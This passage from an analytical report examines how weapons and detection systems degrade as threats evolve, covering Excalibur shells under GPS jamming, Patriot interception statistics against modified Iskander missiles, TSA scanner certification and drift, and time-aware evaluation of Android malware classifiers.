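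The two samples come from different places as well as different years, which weakens the comparison. If pilots aimed at woodland more often in 2026, the ratio would rise even with no change in the bombs. But a Ukrainian soldier on the Zaporizhzhia front also said the bombs were much more accurate than in 2024 and 2025, when most fell in fields.

### Did the warning system work?

The Pentagon has procedures for noticing when a threat has changed. Its *DoDI 5000.86* (2020) requires officials to use intelligence about foreign threats when buying weapons. The main document is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, which describes what a weapon is likely to face during its life. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, a weapons programme under DOT&E's oversight needs its own VOLT report unless both DOT&E and the official who approves the programme waive it.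 The Defense Intelligence Agency validates the reports for some of the largest programmes.

A Department of Defense guidebook (2021) also covers critical intelligence parameters. Each is a threshold for a foreign capability, such as a jammer's power, beyond which the American weapon might no longer do its job. Intelligence that an adversary has crossed the threshold triggers a review, much as some AI companies' rules call for retesting a model after a large enough change. For Excalibur, a sensible threshold would be the jamming strength at which the shell loses GPS too early to land within 10 metres.

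It is not publicly known whether Excalibur had such a parameter, and no review is public. A senior US defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some precision weapons. If that is right, the Pentagon forecast the problem correctly, and sending the shells anyway may have been sensible because they were useful for months.

By the time the United States ended Excalibur deliveries in late 2023, the hit rate had been below 10% for months and Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using the shell. A Ukrainian official said that Kyiv shared its findings and got no response. The US official denied that bureaucracy had caused delays and said that fixes sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. JDAM bombs did get improved guidance about three months after their first use, which shows that reporting problems to the United States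 could lead to fixes.

Before the war, *Defense Intelligence* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the Pentagon had no certification for some of the staff who bring threat information to weapons programmes. Descriptions of the shell have been slow to change. The 2026 budget still buys Excalibur Ib, and the summary on HigherGov, a procurement database, describes it as resistant to GPS jamming. In December 2025, Defence Industry Europe's *Raytheon reports successful Excalibur HTK seeker design verification test* gave its accuracy as under 2 metres and its combat use as more than 1,400 rounds, less than half the number in the Ukrainian study alone.

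Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the new receivers do better. DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* says that one set of M-code receivers completed a round of testing on a drone in September 2025 and that a classified report will follow.

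## Patriot interceptors and the modified Iskander missile

The Iskander-M is a Russian ballistic missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. Ukraine's only dependable defence against it is Patriot, an American system that launches interceptor missiles from the ground. In May 2025 the Ukrainian Air Force said that Russia had improved its ballistic missiles and made them harder to stop. That October the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had dropped from 37% in August to 6% in September. (UNN's *Russian missile modernization outpaces Ukrainian Patriot defense system*, a summary of the article, dates the 37% to July.)

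Patriot's decline against the modified Iskander looks like Excalibur's, but the evidence is better. Ukraine published counts of missiles launched and shot down almost daily until August 2026, so outsiders can examine the claimed decline, which becomes less certain when they do.

### How Patriot chooses an interception point

Patriot's radar tracks the incoming missile. Software fits a path to the measurements, extends it forward, and finds a point that an interceptor can reach at the same moment as the missile. The interceptor flies towards that point while the radar updates the prediction. Near the end, the interceptor's own small radar guides it in. According to AP's *Why Russia’s ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses*, all this must happen within minutes, and the final engagement may last only seconds.

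Predicting the missile's path is fairly easy if it simply falls, but the Iskander can steer, and a turn makes the prediction wrong. If the missile begins to accelerate sideways at a rate a when t seconds remain before the predicted interception, it ends up ½at² from the predicted point. At an illustrative 10 g (98 m/s²), a turn that starts two seconds before interception moves the missile 196 metres, and one that starts half a second before moves it 12 metres. PAC-3, the interceptor designed for ballistic missiles, has to collide with its target, so it would miss in both cases unless it turned too.

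Suppose the interceptor needs τ seconds to detect the turn and respond, and can then accelerate sideways at a rate b. To catch up, it needs

½b(t − τ)² ≥ ½at², or b/a ≥ (t / (t − τ))²

With τ = 0.3 seconds, the interceptor must turn 1.4 times as hard as the missile if the missile starts its turn two seconds before they meet, 2 times as hard if it starts one second before, and more than 6 times as hard if it starts half a second before. A late turn is therefore harder to follow, although it moves the missile less. A turn in the last tenth of a second moves the missile only half a metre, which is too little to help it evade the interceptor.

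A steeper, faster descent leaves less time for every step of the interception. It also lets the missile turn harder, because the sideways force it can generate is proportional to air density times the square of its speed. At the same altitude, doubling the speed quadruples the force. Decoys can also lead the defense to predict the path of the wrong object, even if the prediction itself is perfect.

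### Trajectory, decoys and salvos

RUSI's *Iskander* (2025), a commentary by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, weighs three explanations for the lower interception rate without choosing one.

Russia may be firing the missile on a higher arc, which would shorten its range but make its descent steeper and faster. This would fit Russia's targets in the autumn of 2025, when it aimed many missiles at training sites around Sumy, Poltava and Kropyvnytskyi, most of them within 150 to 200 kilometres of Russian-held territory. In a 2017 exercise, an Iskander reportedly climbed to 100 kilometres on a flight of only 140 kilometres, though most accounts put the missile's ceiling at 50 kilometres. The officials who spoke to the Financial Times described a slightly different path, a normal flight that ends in a sudden steep dive or swerve.

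The main objection to the trajectory explanation is that PAC-3 has succeeded against test targets representing medium-range missiles, which come down much faster than an Iskander can. RUSI infers that the interceptor must be able to turn very sharply. This is reasonable but not decisive, since RUSI does not say whether those targets swerved late in flight. Intercepting a fast missile on a predictable path is a different test from intercepting a slower one that turns at the last moment. Ukraine also uses the PAC-2 GEM-T interceptor, which RUSI thinks may cope less well with sharp turns.

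Reports that Russia upgraded the Iskander's software are more consistent with improved decoys than with a new trajectory, which would need little or no new software. The public learned in 2022 that the missile can carry six decoys in its base. The original decoys probably achieved little because PAC-3's radar is good at telling decoys from warheads. An improved decoy would have to detect the interceptor's narrow radar beam and quickly return false echoes, which is largely a matter of software.

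TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said in May 2025 that the modified missiles carried radar decoys. But TWZ also reproduces a 2024 post about an upgraded Iskander that had none, and RUSI found claims about software but no concrete evidence of improved decoys.

RUSI is least convinced by the explanation that Russia is simply overwhelming Patriot with large salvos. On 29 October 2025, Russia launched more than 700 drones and missiles, and Ukraine stopped none of the nine ballistic missiles among them. But Ukraine had faced large mixed salvos throughout the war, and in many attacks nothing else struck the places the Iskanders hit. *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of launches from September 2022 to October 2024, found that missile type predicted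 interception much better than the number launched.

RUSI adds that Ukraine seems to intercept a larger share of Iskanders when Russia fires more of them at once. A Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, found that Russia often aims strikes of fewer than ten ballistic missiles at areas without advanced air defences, and needs big barrages to do serious damage to Kyiv, which has Patriots. Ukraine may therefore intercept more of the large salvos because Russia sends them to better-defended areas, even if their size makes Kyiv harder to defend.

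### All or nothing

By the count RUSI uses, Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals (an air-launched relative) in 345 attacks between September 2022 and 24 October 2025. Ukraine intercepted 227 of them, or 24%, but few attacks had a rate close to that average. In 273 attacks Ukraine intercepted nothing. RUSI writes that 593 missiles got through, but subtracting 227 from 939 leaves 712. The 593 figure would make sense if it counts only the missiles fired in those 273 attacks. In that case, Ukraine shot down about two-thirds of the missiles in the other 72 attacks.

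RUSI's figures for 2025, which include the KN-23, a similar North Korean missile, do not show a simple decline.

| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year to early summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The interception rate halved between the summer and October, but October was slightly better than the start of the year. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that modified missiles caused the drop, because the Air Force was already talking about improved missiles in May, before its best months. A US inspector general, relying on the Defense Intelligence Agency, also reported that Ukraine was struggling against missiles that manoeuvred. One of the report's two examples was an attack on 9 July in which Ukraine shot down or suppressed seven of 13 missiles, a rate more than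 twice the average for the war.

Russia attacked with these missiles 50 times from June to September. Ukraine intercepted none in 36 of those attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in just six. In one of those six, it shot down all eight missiles, and in another it shot down 17 of 27.

### Testing whether the fall was chance

The usual way to compare 67 of 179 with 14 of 78 is to pool them, which gives an overall rate of 31.5%, and ask how large a gap would arise by chance if that rate applied to both.

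Standard error = √(0.315 × 0.685 × (1/179 + 1/78)) ≈ 0.063

z = (0.374 − 0.179) / 0.063 ≈ 3.1

The gap is 3.1 standard errors wide, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about once in 500 times. By this calculation, the fall was almost certainly real.

But the test assumes that every missile is an independent trial, like a coin toss. Eight missiles aimed at one city on one night face the same batteries, the same crews and the same stock of interceptors, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, D, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size,

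D = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of missiles in an attack and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If r is 0, D is 1 and the ordinary test is right. If r is 1, all the missiles in an attack share one fate, and an attack with eight missiles carries no more information than one missile.

Clustering divides z by √D, where D is the design effect. If we assume D is 5, z falls to 3.1 / √5 ≈ 1.4, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. The 78 missiles fired in October would then provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

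Setting D to 5 is an assumption, but it suits these data. RUSI does not list every attack, and filling in plausible sizes for the unlisted summer attacks gives a D of roughly 3 to 5. With D at 3, z for the October drop is 1.8, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96. For the rise from 20 of 128 to 67 of 179, the same correction with D at 5 lowers z from 4.2 to 1.9. The data are slightly better evidence that Ukraine's defence improved in the summer than that it collapsed in October. Even the corrected z for October overstates the evidence, because October attracted attention for looking bad.

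The true rate may still have fallen. With so few effective trials, a test at the usual significance threshold would detect a halving less than a third of the time.

### Monthly figures and why they disagree

The fullest public series of interception rates comes from the monthly *Ukraine Air War Monitor* by the data analyst Marcus Welsch. Kyiv Dialogue publishes it with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and some issues appear under Welsch's name and others under a publisher's. The series starts high, with a rate of 44% for August 2025 (Welsch, 2025, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VIII*).

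| Month | Ballistic missiles fired | Share intercepted | Issue credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 52 | 44% | Welsch |
| October 2025 | 108 | 15% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| November 2025 | 106 | about 30% | Welsch |
| December 2025 | 57 | about 25% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| January 2026 | 76 | 40% | Welsch |
| February 2026 | 118 | about 35% | Welsch |
| March 2026 | 42 | about 35% | Welsch |
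| April 2026 | 48 | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 92 | 26% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| June 2026 | 94 | 41% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| July 2026 | 123 | 28% | Kyiv Dialogue |

The October total was 240% higher than September's, so Russia fired about 32 ballistic missiles in September. The 6% interception rate for that month, the most alarming number in the press, therefore rested on about two interceptions. UNN's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted most ballistic missiles and over 400 Shaheds* reports that Ukraine shot down six of nine missiles over Kyiv on 14 November. A night like that in September would have raised the month's rate from 6% to about 20%.

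RUSI's 37% for the summer covers four months, including September, when interception was poor. The Financial Times' 37% covers a single month, so the match is a coincidence.

Analysts also disagree about the interception rate in a single month. For October 2025, Welsch's series gives 15%, whereas OBOZ.UA's *Россия применила рекордное количество баллистических ракет с начала полномасштабной войны* (2025) reports 31 interceptions of 89 Iskander-M, KN-23 and unidentified ballistic missiles, or 35%. The Air Force's monthly total, in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defense forces destroy over 11,000 Russian drones, missiles in October*, was 17 Iskander-Ms and KN-23s destroyed, which is 19% of OBOZ.UA's 89 launches.

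The dispute over July 2026 is mostly about the number fired. Welsch's series implies about 34 interceptions out of 123, while the Defence Ministry reported 29 out of 195, or 15% (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepted 29 out of 195 Russian ballistic missiles in July* (2026)). A month earlier, their interception rates had almost agreed, at 41% and 40%. The counts probably differ because analysts define "ballistic" differently. Russia also fires S-300 and S-400 anti-aircraft missiles at ground targets, and its Zircon, technically a cruise missile, is fast enough that only Patriot can stop it. An interception rate that includes these weapons can fall when Russia uses more of them, even if the Iskander has not changed.

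### Where the missiles go and how many interceptors remain

Ukraine had about six Patriot batteries in 2025, too few to cover the country. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot stops 60% of missiles aimed at places it covers and that nothing stops the rest. If Russia aims 62% of its missiles at covered places, the national interception rate is 37%. If Russia lowers that share to 30%, the rate is 18%. This change in targeting would reproduce the fall from summer to October without any change to the missile or to Patriot.

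There is some evidence that more missiles were aimed at places outside Patriot's reach. OBOZ.UA reported that most ballistic strikes in October 2025 hit places without a system able to stop them, though it also blamed the missile's new ability to manoeuvre for the low interception rate. RUSI cites the shift towards Sumy, Poltava and Kropyvnytskyi as evidence of a steeper trajectory, but moving strikes out of Patriot's reach could by itself lower the national interception rate.

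RUSI counted only attacks on places known to have a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa, and still found a downward trend. Interception rates there were about 15% over 2024, and no month in 2025 had a very high rate. This is the best public evidence that Patriot became less effective. But the trend began before the reports of modified missiles, and some launchers may have had no interceptors to fire.

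The 2026 figures depend mostly on interceptor stocks. During large attacks aimed mainly at Kyiv, Ukraine's interception rate fell from 44% on 15 June to 17% on 2 July and zero on 6 July. Russia is unlikely to have redesigned its missiles in three weeks, and Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* attributes the fall to dwindling interceptor stocks. Bloomberg found that the rate tended to improve around the time President Volodymyr Zelensky announced new Patriot deliveries. The United States had few interceptors to spare because it had used so many in its war with Iran.

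ACLED (2026), a conflict-monitoring organisation, describes Russia relying more on ballistic and Zircon missiles to exploit the shortage of interceptors. More of these missiles then arrive when Ukraine can engage the fewest, which further lowers the interception rate.

By the autumn of 2026, the interception rate was almost useless as a measure of how well Patriot worked, because Ukraine had so few interceptors. From September to November, Ukraine intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8%, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The difference from the summer of 2025 has a z of 8.3, or 3.7 with a design effect of 5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But Zelensky said that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month. Crews usually need two for each ballistic missile, so even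 if every engagement succeeded, a month's supply could stop only about six of the roughly 120 missiles that Russia was firing, or 5%. Ukraine did slightly better than that, perhaps by using older stock or firing single interceptors.

Journalists had begun to infer the supply of interceptors from the interception rate. When Ukraine shot down two ballistic missiles in one night in September, the Los Angeles Times' *Russia's ballistic missile and jet-propelled drone blitz keeps Kyiv on edge* (2026) took this as a sign that new interceptors had arrived. That is a sensible guess, but a rate used to estimate supply cannot then be used to judge how well the interceptors work.

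A better measure would be the number of missiles destroyed per interceptor fired, which would correct for effort much as the sweep rate did over the Bay of Biscay, but Ukraine does not publish it. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Air Force faces backlash* (2026) reports that the Air Force also stopped giving daily numbers of ballistic missiles after 8 August 2026, partly because it disliked the headlines when it intercepted none of 28. That decision removed evidence when people most needed it, and the 331 launches in the autumn figure are therefore an outside group's estimate.

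### When both sides change

Ihnat said in May 2025 that he thought Ukraine's partners were already working to improve Patriot. The dates and contents of any software updates are not public, so outsiders cannot tell when Patriot, as well as the missile, changed.

The interception rate's recovery to between 35% and 41% in several months of 2026 could reflect a successful update, a delivery of interceptors, or a Russian decision to aim at Kyiv. The recovery is evidence against the idea that the modified Iskander had permanently defeated Patriot. An update could also improve a weapon while its success rate falls, as may have happened with JDAM bombs in 2023.

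Combat fills at most two cells of the four-cell comparison, old software against the old missile and new software against the new missile, and under different conditions. Recordings may partly fill the missing cells. A Western official familiar with Patriot's performance data told the Financial Times that the first sign of the upgrade was a sharp drop in interceptions, followed by a pattern of missiles changing course in ways that earlier recordings did not show, so radar tracks from before and after the modification evidently exist.

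Engineers could replay both sets of tracks through both versions of the software and measure how far each predicted interception point lay from the missile's actual position. This would test the prediction separately from the supply of interceptors and the choice of targets, though it would not show whether an interceptor could make the final turn or tell the missile from a decoy. The engineers would also need tracks recorded after the update was finished, because software tuned on the earlier flights would do well on those flights even if it predicted new ones poorly.

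## Explosives scanners at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and baggage at about 440 US airports. It tests each model of scanner before buying it, and it relies on those tests more than an army relies on weapons tests, because real bombs almost never pass through a baggage scanner. Patriot crews learn within minutes whether an interceptor worked, but a baggage scanner could lose much of its ability to detect bombs and run for years without an obvious failure.

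Checked bags usually go through a machine that works like a hospital CT scanner. It builds a picture from X-rays, measures the physical characteristics of the objects inside and sounds an alarm if one resembles an explosive. An officer can then swab the bag and test the swab for chemical residue in a trace detector. Checkpoints also have body scanners and bottled liquid scanners.

### How TSA writes a standard and certifies a machine

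Each type of machine has its own detection standard, and the details are secret. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019) describes the general form. A standard lists the explosives the machine must detect, with the smallest mass that counts as a threat and the range of densities the material can have. It also sets a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that set off an alarm. The limit on false alarms prevents a machine from passing by alarming on every bag.

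A new standard often begins with intelligence about a homemade explosive. Government scientists estimate how much of it would threaten an aircraft, partly by detonating some and comparing the blast with that of a known explosive. Because recipes vary, they make and scan several representative mixtures. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses the scans to define a "region of responsibility", a range of densities and average atomic numbers that covers the material. Manufacturers write software that sounds an alarm for objects in that range. Some harmless objects are also in the range, which causes some of the false alarms.

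A government laboratory then certifies the machine. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) describes the procedure the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used before TSA existed. Testers scanned a standard set of bags with similar contents, some containing real explosives, and measured the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the number of bags scanned per hour. They tested one machine of each model, and the certificate covered every later copy. Under TSA, a certified model also goes through reliability tests and a trial at selected airports.

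### When the standard moves

The FAA set requirements for checked-baggage scanners in 1998, and TSA revised them in November 2005 and January 2010. According to GAO's *TSA Has Enhanced Its Explosives Detection Requirements for Checked Baggage* (2011), TSA did not begin installing machines that met the 2005 version until 2009. In January 2011 part of the fleet was still operating to the 1998 requirements, though the exact number of machines is secret.

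Some of these machines already contained the newer software, but TSA had not switched it on. It first wanted to compare false alarm rates under the old and new requirements, to see whether airports would need more staff. It had put off that comparison because it expected Project Newton, a computer model of explosions inside aircraft, to change the requirements again. Project Newton started in 2007 and was still unfinished in April 2011, so the machines were still operating under the older requirements.

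A machine set to the 1998 level still performed as certified, but its certification had become a less reliable indicator of whether it would detect a bomb built in 2011. Unlike a malware classifier, which can learn from new samples, a scanner keeps the same detection window until someone installs or activates new software.

Writing that software takes a long time. Some explosives on the 2010 list were so unstable that scientists struggled to collect the data manufacturers needed. TSA had started the purchase before the data were ready, which delayed the purchase by more than seven months. In 2019 GAO found that developing, testing and installing equipment for a new standard took two to seven years. The table shows the status of four types of machine in August 2019.

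| Machine | Approval date of the standard in use | Newer standards | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked-baggage scanner | 2010 | 2012, 2014, 2018 | TSA skipped the 2012 version and was installing the 2014 one |
| Carry-on X-ray | 2010 | 2012, 2014 | TSA skipped the 2012 version; one of two makers had a certified upgrade |
| Bottled liquid scanner | 2006 | 2012, 2017 | TSA favoured new technology; the 2017 version added little |
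| Body scanner | 2010 or 2012 | Two in 2016 | Makers could not yet meet them |

These dates overstate the gap somewhat. TSA deliberately writes standards that no manufacturer can meet, to give manufacturers a target, and the existing liquid scanners already had most of the abilities the 2017 standard required. But the delay was real for checked baggage, where TSA expected to finish installing the 2014 version in September 2023, more than nine years after approving it.

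Upgrading only one machine in a sequence can waste much of the improvement. GAO warned in 2011 that the new baggage scanners would detect some explosives that trace detectors were not required to detect. Suppose the scanner alarms on 90% of bombs made from such a material, the trace detector recognises 30% of those, and officers clear any bag that does not trigger the trace detector. The two machines together would stop only 27% of the bombs. TSA said it was considering extra equipment and new procedures to close the gap.

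### When the machine degrades

A machine can also stop meeting a standard that has not changed. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, took a sample of trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in its laboratory. Some units of each type no longer met their requirements for detection, false alarms or both. One trace detector had a detection rate far below the requirement.

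TSA blamed poor maintenance and tightened its controls. But it did not test installed machines for detection afterwards, so it could not tell how well the new controls worked. GAO does not report the sample size or the number of failures, so the results give little indication of how common the problem was. Some of the machines may have been below standard when they left the factory, since certification is based on a test of a single machine.

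TSA officials argued that daily calibration helped ensure that machines still met requirements. For a checked-baggage scanner, an officer runs a test kit containing items of various densities through the machine and checks that they appear correctly on the screen. This shows that the machine is working and can recognise those items, but not whether it would detect the explosives on the list at the required rate in a full suitcase.

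A scanner can pass calibration and still get worse at detecting explosives. Suppose its software alarms on any reading above 100, and an explosive gives readings that average 110 with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is two standard deviations below the average, so the scanner misses about 2% of samples. If a worn part doubles the standard deviation to 10, the threshold is only one standard deviation below the average, and the scanner misses about 16%. The average reading is still correct, so an officer who checks that a test item looks right on the screen may not notice the change.

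In 1998, the National Research Council recommended frequent monitoring at airports with simple test objects, and an occasional check with a standard set of bags to confirm that each machine still performed as it had at the factory. Daily calibration is a form of monitoring, but in 2019 TSA had no equivalent of the occasional check. Defense Daily's *TSA Not Monitoring Key Performance Requirements For Body Scanners, IG Says* reports that the DHS inspector general found the same gap with body scanners, whose detection rate TSA was not monitoring.

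Repairs and upgrades can also change a machine's performance. The National Research Council recommended periodic tests of the whole machine, because several small changes may together worsen its performance even if each seems harmless.

### Testing without explosives

TSA told GAO that it could not test with live explosives in airports. It said it could send small machines such as trace detectors to a laboratory, but that moving body scanners would not be feasible. It added that no rule required such tests and that other layers of security could catch what a faulty machine missed.

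It is hard to design a safe substitute for explosives in scanner tests. The National Research Council pointed out that inspectors can test a metal detector by carrying a weapon through it, because a few guns may represent all guns, but even several explosives cannot represent all the materials and arrangements that a baggage scanner must detect.

GAO agreed that using live explosives in airports was too dangerous and that moving large machines might be costly, but said TSA could develop other measures. Under federal internal-control standards, agencies should already monitor performance continuously, so the lack of a specific rule was a poor reason not to. The argument about layers of security is also weak unless TSA knows that the other layers work.

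One alternative is to measure the quality of a scanner's images. There is a national standard for doing this with security CT scanners, and *Luggage Screening Standards Prove Their Value*, from the US measurement agency NIST, shows test objects the agency made for it. According to GAO's testimony to Congress, *TSA Could Better Ensure Detection and Assess the Potential for Discrimination* (Sherman, 2023), TSA would first have to link image quality to laboratory results with live explosives and find the point at which poorer images begin to reduce detection. Measurements of image quality at the airport would then be good evidence about detection.

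In a trial of a CT scanner for air cargo from January 2020 to April 2021, TSA used the manufacturer's test kit to compare the scanner's images at the trial site with earlier laboratory results. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* reports that TSA had not checked whether the kit could reveal every way the scanner might degrade, and had not collected the kit's numerical data. TSA officials said the laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but laboratory officials told GAO that they do not certify test kits.

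### Comparing versions at the same false alarm rate

Upgrading a scanner's software to a new standard usually changes its false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Widening the detection window to cover another explosive also flags more harmless items, such as shampoo and cheese, and lowering the alarm threshold increases both detections and false alarms. A higher detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the new software is better unless testers have compared both versions at the same false alarm rate.

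In an example with invented figures, the new software detects both previously and newly listed explosives at a higher rate, but raises twice as many false alarms.

| Software and setting | False alarm rate | Detection, old list | Detection, newly listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| New software, as delivered | 20% | 90% | 84% |
| New software, adjusted to match | 10% | 80% | 71% |

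The last row is calculated by assuming that the software gives each object a score, that scores follow bell curves with the same spread for harmless objects and explosives, and that an alarm sounds above a threshold. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 10% requires raising the threshold by 0.44 standard deviations. This lowers detection of the old explosives from 90% to 80% and of the new ones from 84% to 71%.

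The ten-point gain on the old list disappears because it came entirely from a more sensitive setting. The old software could have matched it if TSA had lowered the threshold and accepted 20% false alarms. The upgrade's actual improvement is the 41-point gain that remains on the newly listed explosives.

False alarms create a lot of work because nearly every bag is harmless. TSA reported screening about 1.4 million checked bags a day in 2019. A 10% false alarm rate would mean about 140,000 false alarms a day, and a 20% rate would mean 280,000. If each takes five minutes to resolve, the higher rate adds about 11,700 hours of work a day. TSA had good reason to compare the rates before switching on the 2005 software, but it did not have good reason to take years to do so.

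Testers should compare the versions at the same false alarm rate, one that airports have enough staff to handle, because one version may be better at 10% and another at 2%. They should also run both versions on the same bags, since what passengers pack changes with the seasons.

In 2016 TSA installed software aimed at a specific threat on a limited number of body scanners, then stopped after testing its effect on operations. GAO found no record of how officials had weighed the better protection against that effect. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* reports a TSA official's statement that a later upgrade improved detection and halved false alarms. If so, the two versions can be compared without matching them on either measure, because the new one is better on both.

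The public evidence covers only the alarms. Sherman reports that about 52% of passengers received a pat-down in TSA's 2022 assessment, compared with 25 to 27% at 20 airports using the new software in 2023. Those results were preliminary, and pat-downs are only a rough measure of false alarms. Averages can also hide large differences between passengers. Officers told GAO that the scanners alarmed frequently on transgender passengers and on people with religious headwear or certain hairstyles, and in 2023 TSA was still collecting data on how often this happened.

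### What TSA has done since 2020

In April 2020 TSA adopted a policy of reviewing each type of machine six to twelve months after it enters service, and periodically after that. TSA decided to check the components on which detection depends, such as image quality, rather than measure detection directly. By May 2023 it had completed two initial reviews and one periodic review. Sherman credited the agency with notable progress, including use of the national image-quality standard for checked-baggage scanners. But GAO still had doubts about the data from the periodic reviews, and TSA had no specific plans for testing the detection performance of body scanners and CT scanners.

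GAO had asked TSA in 2019 to develop and carry out a process for checking installed machines. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a web page that tracks the recommendations, records that TSA had not fully met either request by August 2023. TSA had begun to check its machines, but its policy set no clear timetable for the periodic reviews and did not specify the performance that machines had to show in them. TSA also still had to demonstrate a review process for every type of machine. According to Sherman, TSA expected to amend the policy by the end of 2023 but said that limited resources would probably delay reviews of all its machines.

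Replacing machines takes even longer. In 2018, TSA planned to have 883 CT scanners for carry-on bags in place by fiscal 2026. *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), in which the US airlines' trade association A4A asked Congress for more money, cites a TSA estimate that at current funding the scanners will not reach the whole system until fiscal 2049.

Reviews of the machines can also miss a change in how airports use them, which can cause problems even for a scanner in perfect condition. In 2025 TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the DHS inspector general then sent undercover testers through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives, and questioned whether the scanners were capable enough for the new rule. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reports that the inspector general's classified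 report found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively.

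## Android malware classifiers

AndroZoo, a public archive, holds more than 22 million dated Android apps, so researchers can train a malware detector on one year's apps and test it on apps from each month that followed. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) did this with two detectors trained on apps from 2014 and never updated. On a scale from 0 to 1, both scored above 0.7 in early 2015 and below 0.15 by the end of 2018.

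### How a classifier learns

A malware classifier learns from apps already labeled as malware or harmless. Drebin, a well-known academic design, turns each app into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests the phone's location or contains a particular web address. Training gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature is more typical of malware. Drebin then adds up the weights of a new app's features and flags the app if the total passes a threshold. DeepDrebin feeds the same features into a neural network, which can also learn from combinations of them.

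The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus programs. Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags):

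F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Why random splits inflate the score

Researchers have usually tested classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all their apps, divide them into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. This works well when future apps resemble past ones, but malware comes in families of closely related variants. Suppose a family of 100 near-identical apps first appears in 2017. After shuffling, about 90 of them are in the training data, and the classifier easily recognises the other ten. A classifier trained in 2014 would have had no examples of that family.

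The original version of *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared shuffled and time-ordered evaluation on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 on shuffled data, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. The F1 of MaMaDroid, another published classifier, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The shuffled scores were misleading from the start, and anyone with the same apps could have discovered this by sorting them by date.

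TESSERACT is also the name of the researchers' free testing software, which enforces three rules for dividing the data.

Every training app must be older than every test app. This rule removes the advantage that shuffling gives.

The malware and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same months. If the harmless apps are newer, a classifier can do well by recognising functions that Android added recently, without learning anything about malware. Breaking this rule raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the larger study.

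The test must also contain a realistic share of malware. A program that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of the test apps are malware, but 0.18 when 10% are. Pendlebury and colleagues trained one version of MaMaDroid on data that was 90% malware. It scored 0.96 on a test with the same share and 0.30 on a test with 10%.

Both studies set the share of malware at 10%, a rough average of estimates that ran from 6% to nearly 19%. This choice can change a classifier's F1 score a lot. A classifier that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 10% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.52 if 6% of apps are malware, but 0.77 if 19% are.

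A test can follow all three rules and still mislead if its harmless apps and malware come from different app stores. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other stores. It scored 0.90 on a test built the same way. When the researchers swapped the stores, so that the malware came from Google Play, it scored 0.08, because it had mostly learned which store an app came from.

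### The area-under-time score

A single F1 for several years of apps hides the decline, so Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a score called area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in test month k and there are N months, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the curve formed by joining a classifier's monthly scores with straight lines. A classifier that was perfect every month would have an AUT of 1.

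Suppose a classifier's F1 over five months is 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, and their mean gives an AUT of about 0.56. A classifier that scored 0.56 every month would have the same AUT, but its F1 in the fifth month would be nearly twice as high. AUT is useful for comparing classifiers over a period, but a buyer who wants to know how a classifier will do next month also needs the monthly scores.

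### Four years without an update

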